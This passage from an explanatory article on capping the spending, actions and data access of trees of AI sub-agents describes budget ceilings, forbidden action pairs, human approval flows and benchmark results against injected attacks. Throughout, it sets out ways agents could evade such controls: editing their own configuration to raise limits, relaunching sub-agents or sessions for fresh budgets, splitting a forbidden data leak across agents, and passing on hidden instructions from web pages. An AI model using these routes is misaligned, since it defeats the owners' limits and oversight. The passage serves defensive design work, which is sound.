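| Compute cost | $20 for model use | A number, and a price for each model |
| Irreversible effects | Two orders that nobody can cancel | Which actions count as irreversible |
| Sensitivity of data | Nothing more confidential than the attendee list | A label for every document |
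| Blast radius | A maximum total score | A score for everything the agents can affect |
| Combinations across domains | No mixing of staff records and outside email | Where one domain ends and another begins |

Depth is easy to measure, and compute cost is fairly easy. Irreversible effects are harder to measure because whether an action can be undone can depend on the seller's terms. For example, a seller may allow an order to be cancelled only within the first hour.

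Blast radius needs the most judgement. The paper scores each resource from 0 to 1, with 40 per cent of the weight on how many people or systems it affects, 40 per cent on how hard a change is to reverse and 20 per cent on the sensitivity of the data. Its sample scores include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.78 for an email to an outsider and 0.88 for a production database. The software adds up the scores as the agents work, so seven calendar changes use 0.98, more than one change to the production database, although few owners would consider them worse. An owner can choose different weights, but with any fixed scores, enough trivial actions will add up to more than a serious one.

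By default, the blast-radius ceiling also falls by 30 per cent at each delegation. If the session starts with a ceiling of 1.0, a sub-agent of the main agent has 0.7, which is too little to send even one email to an outsider. For the handouts buyer to email the printer, the firm would have to start the session with a ceiling of about 1.12.

The paper proves that a sub-agent can never reach more resources than its parent can. The proof covers a single line of agents down from the user and requires each child to inherit the record of what its parent has already used. Like the token's dollar ceiling, this doesn't limit what siblings use in total. Five buyers with a ceiling of 0.7 each could use 3.5 between them, unless the software counts all their actions in the same record.

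### Harmless actions that become harmful together

In the workshop, the badge buyer is allowed to read the attendee list, and the handouts buyer is allowed to email the printer. If the badge buyer reports the names to the purchasing agent, and the purchasing agent includes them in its instructions to the handouts buyer, the handouts buyer could email the firm's attendee list to the printer. Both buyers would have stayed within their scopes, and the email would cost almost nothing.

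To prevent this, the software in *Bounded Agents* keeps a history of the kinds of action agents take in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The simplest bans cover pairs, such as reading confidential data and sending an outside message. An agent could get around some of these bans by saving the data to a new file and sending that file within the firm, so the software can also ban longer sequences. The history has to cover the whole tree of agents, because if each agent had a separate history, two agents could complete any forbidden pair by taking one action each.

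Another approach is to examine what the agents produce together. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, found that agents' contributions can each be acceptable alone and still enable a forbidden use when combined. In their controlled experiments, reviewing the combined material cut the rate of forbidden uses going through from 86.0 per cent to zero, without blocking any of the uses the agents were supposed to complete.

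### What the tests of *Bounded Agents* measured

The main security test assumed that an attacker had already taken control of the model. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks. The test inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. Across 609 pairs of task and attack, protection cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the domain, to zero. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and that of attempts to manipulate records or bookings fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent.

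On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, protection against data theft depended heavily on a complete list of bans. The software blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one forbidden pair from the list let 39.9 per cent of them through. Of the 510 attacks that did direct harm, 60.4 per cent succeeded even with the full list, because they needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope. A wrong payment to a permitted seller would be a similar case.

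Protection also made the agents less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person's approval. With simulated approval, completion of travel tasks did not fall, but completion of office tasks fell from 96.2 to 86.7 per cent.

These numbers are weak evidence about the six ceilings. The AgentDojo attacks failed because of forbidden combinations, the approval threshold or a check against the user's stated purpose, not because a cumulative ceiling ran out. The evidence for the ceilings comes from small scripted tests, such as one in which the software stopped a third money transfer under a limit of two. Delegation was tested mainly in 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and every scenario gave the expected result.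 This shows that the software applies its rules correctly in those scenarios, but not that an owner could choose good scores and limits for a real business.

### When limits on money and calls are enough

A firm may reasonably object that most sub-agents only read and summarise. The worst likely outcome is then a wasted budget or a poor summary, and a cap on money and calls limits the waste. Extra controls also have drawbacks, including the lost tasks in the AgentDojo tests. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, warns that requiring human approval for too many actions makes a system unusable and requiring it for too few leaves gaps.

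The objection is right about agents whose tools only let them read. But a sub-agent told to summarise a document may have every tool its software offers, as Claude Code allows by default. The deletion in Codex began with an ordinary request to tidy a folder. Limits on money and calls are therefore enough only after somebody has restricted the tools, which can take one line in Claude Code.

The risk also depends on what the sub-agent reads. If it summarizes confidential files for a parent that can send email, the combination is risky even though the sub-agent alone is not. Public web pages pose a different risk because they can contain instructions meant for the agents. Claude Code checks a sub-agent's final message for certain suspicious patterns, such as text that imitates its own control tags, and adds a warning for the parent if it finds any. Anthropic says the scan never removes or rewords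 the message, so the parent still receives any instructions hidden in it.

Simple limits could be enough for the workshop's 15 supplier checkers. They need a tool for searching public shop pages, a dollar or two for model use and a handful of calls, but they don't need the firm's logins. The five buyers place orders, and some of them handle the attendee list, so the firm would also need to count their orders and restrict where they can send attendees' names.

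## Who may grant more when a sub-agent runs out?

Suppose the snack buyer spends its $90 share, and the purchasing agent gives it another $90. If this happens four times, the buyer can spend $450 in total, although its balance never exceeds $90.

Whether this breaks the firm's budget depends on where the extra money comes from. If the software subtracts each renewal from the purchasing agent's own balance, even the first renewal fails, because the agent kept only $50. If the software resets the buyer's balance to $90 without subtracting the money from anywhere, each renewal is a new grant that adds to the firm's budget instead of dividing it. With four renewals each, the five buyers could spend $2,250 in total, although the firm approved $500.

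An orchestrator can also renew a budget without a renewal command. For example, it could close the snack buyer and launch a replacement with the same share. How firm a limit is therefore depends on the rule about who may grant more, and these rules differ widely across current systems and proposals.

### Stopping the run

Docker's software ends a run that crosses a budget limit and doesn't offer to continue, though it does offer when a run reaches the limit on the number of rounds. Docker reasons that the owner set the budget deliberately, so raising it should take an edit to the configuration file rather than a click. Sending another message doesn't get around the budget limit, because spending accumulates over the whole session.

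Docker's stop message includes the exact setting to change. Docker also records budget stops separately from errors and normal endings, so an owner who checks later can tell whether a job finished or ran out of budget.

This rule is strict only if the agents can't edit the file or start new sessions. One of Docker's examples is an unattended agent with a 15-minute limit and a tool for running shell commands. If that agent could write to its own configuration file, it could raise the limit for the next run. A program that can start sessions can get more budget without editing the file, because every new session has a new budget.

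The drawback is that work can be left unfinished. If the sub-agent buying handouts is $70 short at two in the morning, the job waits until somebody reads its message.

### Resuming from partial work

In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a sub-agent that reaches its turn limit returns partial work. The parent can use what it has or resume the sub-agent, which keeps its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning. Two built-in sub-agents, for exploring code and for planning, can't be resumed.

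Resuming a sub-agent avoids having to brief a replacement, but it may also renew the allowance. Anthropic's guide to sub-agents doesn't specify whether the turn count starts again. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a related case. If a user's message is still waiting when the main agent reaches its turn limit, the software starts a new turn for that message and counts from zero. That rule may not apply to a resumed sub-agent. A developer could find out by giving a test sub-agent a limit of two turns, resuming it after it stops and counting the turns it then takes.

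If the count does restart, a sub-agent limited to 20 turns and resumed four times can take 100 turns. Some developers may resume sub-agents often. The site claudefa.st, which promotes a kit for Claude Code, recommends keeping one specialist sub-agent per area of work throughout a session and resuming it for each new job. The turn limit would then determine how often the parent gets a report, as it did in Yao's experiments with proofs, but it wouldn't cap the total work.

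The orchestrator can't get around the dollar cap this way. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude Code blocks new sub-agents and stops any still running in the background. But the developer's program can get a new cap by starting another query, since each query has its own. Anthropic's procedure for resuming a sub-agent from code uses a second query. A program that starts another $5 query whenever the last one hits its cap has no overall spending limit unless it also limits the number of queries.

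### Asking the orchestrator

A sub-agent that stops at its limit may be one step from finishing or completely stuck, and its parent may not know which. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the sub-agent pause and ask for help before its budget runs out.

In the POrchestra system, the orchestrator launches each sub-agent with a goal, background information, a set of tools and a number of steps. The sub-agent can pause at any point to report its progress and request a different task, more information, other tools or more steps. It quotes the tool results that support its request. If the orchestrator agrees, the sub-agent continues with its history intact. The orchestrator can also stop it and launch another.

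The software checks both the sub-agent's own remaining steps and the total remaining for the run. In two of the three sets of tests, a run had 300 steps and could launch up to 10 sub-agents, with 30 steps each by default. Ten sub-agents at the default would use all 300 steps, so giving one 20 more leaves 20 fewer for the rest. In the third set, which involved fixing software, the total was 500 steps and the default was 50.

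In one recorded run, a sub-agent had to find Greenland's 2020 population estimate on Wikipedia as the site stood on 1 January 2021. After 26 searches and page visits, it had found only newer figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, an example of how to retrieve old versions and a budget of 15 steps. The sub-agent found the figure with its next action. With only more steps, it would probably have kept running similar searches.

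The table shows the share of tasks POrchestra completed with three models as sub-agents. The figures in brackets are for the best of the other systems, which had the same total number of steps.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 research questions (GAIA) | 71.5% (63.6%) | 78.2% (76.4%) | 77.6% (75.2%) |
| 128 tasks with simulated apps such as email and calendars (GAIA2) | 47.7% (39.8%) | 53.9% (46.9%) | 55.5% (44.5%) |
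| 100 software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 71.0% (70.0%) | 77.0% (76.0%) | 79.0% (78.0%) |

POrchestra did best in every column, but it led by just one problem out of 100 on software faults. The gains were larger on GAIA2, where new messages and events can change the task while the agents work.

The option to change the number of steps contributed the least. When Feng and colleagues turned it off, success on GAIA2 fell by 6.3 percentage points, or 8 of the 128 tasks, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Success fell by 7.1 points when they turned off changes to tools, 7.8 for changes to background information and 10.2 for changes to the task itself. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found no benefit from redividing money partway through a job, but their tasks had fairly stable costs, so there was less to correct.

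Requests for help and the replies to them made up about 9 per cent of POrchestra's cost on GAIA2 and an estimated 35 per cent on GAIA. Its total cost was still lower than that of the two other orchestrated systems in the comparison, because routine planning and the sub-agents' work cost less.

These results show that an orchestrator can usefully adjust sub-agents' tasks and resources within a fixed total, but the conditions were easier than in the workshop. The budget counted steps, not money. Only one sub-agent worked at a time, so the orchestrator never had to choose between two that needed the same steps at once.

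### Asking the person who granted the budget

In the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (*AESP*; Wang, 2026), a person decides whether to grant more. The protocol is a design for agents that make payments in cryptocurrency. The agents can't sign payments themselves, so a separate program signs each one after checking it against a policy that the owner has signed.

To launch a handouts buyer under this protocol, the purchasing agent would need the owner to sign a certificate and a policy for the buyer. The signing program would accept the policy only if the purchasing agent had every permission the policy grants and enough budget left to cover the buyer's limit. If the limit were $90, the program would reserve that amount from the purchasing agent's $500, leaving $410 for everything else.

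When the buyer spent $60 on paper, the program would debit both the buyer's budget and the purchasing agent's. The purchasing agent's debit has to come out of the reserved $90, because otherwise a $60 purchase would make $150 of its budget unavailable. The same rule applies at each level, so the agents together can't spend more than the first agent's limit.

If the buyer then tried to place a $160 order, the budget check would fail and the program would send a request to the owner's device. The request includes the reason, an urgency level and the chain of agents above the buyer. The owner can approve, reject or modify the payment, but no parent agent can approve it, even if that parent has unspent money. By default, the request expires after 30 minutes.

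Raising an agent's spending limit requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check, even when the money is already in the root budget. If the badge buyer finished with $50 unspent and the purchasing agent wanted to give it to the handouts buyer, the owner would have to confirm the higher limit, although the firm's total would still be $500.

An owner may be able to avoid that stricter check through ordinary payment requests. A payment that fails the budget check goes to ordinary review, so the owner could apparently approve several excess payments one at a time without confirming a higher limit.

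AESP's limits also reset each day, week or month. A limit of $500 a day allows $1,000 over two days unless the owner also sets a lower weekly limit or an early expiry date. To cap total spending on a single job such as the workshop, the owner would need to set one of these.

Wang has built the software and tested that its parts work, but reports no results on how well the protocol stops bad payments or how much it slows good ones. The guarantee assumes that agents cannot get to the signing keys any other way.

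### The cost in time and attention

Under AESP, the owner of the workshop would have to sign 20 policies, one for each sub-agent. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes. A tree with 84 sub-agents, which Claude Code's default depth allows if each agent launches four others, would take 42 minutes. OpenClaw's full default tree would take about 32.5 hours.

The requests also arrive at different times, because the buyers can't ask for supplier checkers until they have started. If the owner takes 10 minutes to answer each round of requests, no supplier checker starts until at least 20 minutes into the job. If the owner is in an hour-long meeting, a request sent at the beginning of it expires before the owner sees it.

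People may also approve frequent requests without reading them. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, which leaves the reviewer 36 seconds for each. AESP doesn't limit the number of requests or detect when a reviewer has stopped paying attention, and Wang lists this as an unsolved problem.

It could happen without an attacker. Wang's target is for the checks to block or refer at most 5 per cent of legitimate requests. A tree of agents that made 1,000 legitimate payments a day could meet this target and still refer 50 a day to the owner.

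Wang gives no data on how carefully people read such requests, and the planned experiments assume that the reviewer always responds in the best way. The tests by Xu and colleagues and those in *Bounded Agents* don't provide such data either, because they used software in place of the person.

### Moving money and adding money

The firm can reduce the number of requests by letting the orchestrator move money within the root budget, while only the firm can raise that budget. If the handouts buyer needs another $70, the purchasing agent can take it from what the badge and cable buyers have returned. The firm still can't lose more than $500, and nobody has to wait for approval. Adding $70 to the root budget, however, would commit the firm to spending money it hasn't approved.

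In a larger tree, each request can go up one level at a time until it reaches an agent with enough unassigned money. An agent that checks suppliers and needs $5 more can get it from the buyer agent above it, much as a parent in L3M lends model calls to its children. If all 20 sub-agents run out once and their parents can cover 19 of the requests, the firm has to read only the remaining one.

Transfers can still do harm when the total is fixed. Suppose the snack buyer keeps retrying a broken checkout page and requests more money each time it runs out. The purchasing agent could give it everything the other buyers return, leaving none of it for the handouts buyer. The firm would in effect have a shared pool, with a language model deciding who gets the money.

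Better requests can help the orchestrator decide. Feng and colleagues tried removing one part of the sub-agents' messages at a time, and removing the quoted tool results did the most damage. But a shop's web page can be misleading, so quoting it accurately doesn't guarantee a good decision. A safer rule would also cap the total any one buyer can receive over the whole job, including renewals and money given to replacements. With a cap of $180, the handouts buyer could still pay its $160, and the snack buyer could waste at most $180.

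Some shares reflect a decision by the owner as well as a forecast. The firm may have limited the handouts buyer to $90 because it wants to see a quotation before paying any printer more. The purchasing agent shouldn't override that limit just because it has money left. The table applies this distinction to several changes.

| Change | Effect on the firm's limits | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
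| Move $70 to a buyer whose share was only an estimate | None | Purchasing agent |
| Move $70 to a buyer that the firm limited on purpose | The total stays at $500, but the buyer's limit rises | Firm |
| Give up $20 in exchange for 10 more tool calls | Less money, more actions | Firm |
| Allow a third order that nobody can cancel | One more irreversible action | Firm |
| Add $70 to the root budget | The total rises to $570 | Firm |

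The software can apply these rules only if the owner marks at the start which shares are estimates and which are firm limits. Feng and colleagues likewise recommend keeping sub-agents' requests within explicit limits on what they may do, and having people oversee actions with serious consequences.

Even a few requests to raise the total can be hard to judge. They tend to arrive late, for example when the firm has already spent $480 of a $500 budget and refusing another $70 would leave it with no handouts. Each increase looks small beside the money already spent, but four increases of $70 would bring the budget to $780. A request should therefore show the original budget, every increase so far and the new total.

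Making approval harder could also help. Docker requires the owner to edit a file to approve an increase, which is difficult to do by reflex, but the run ends in the meantime. The software could instead pause the agents with their work intact and require the owner to edit a setting before they continue.

The firm could also approve a $100 reserve in advance for the purchasing agent to use if the job costs more than expected. That avoids a late request, but it makes the root budget $600, and the firm should approve it as a $600 budget.
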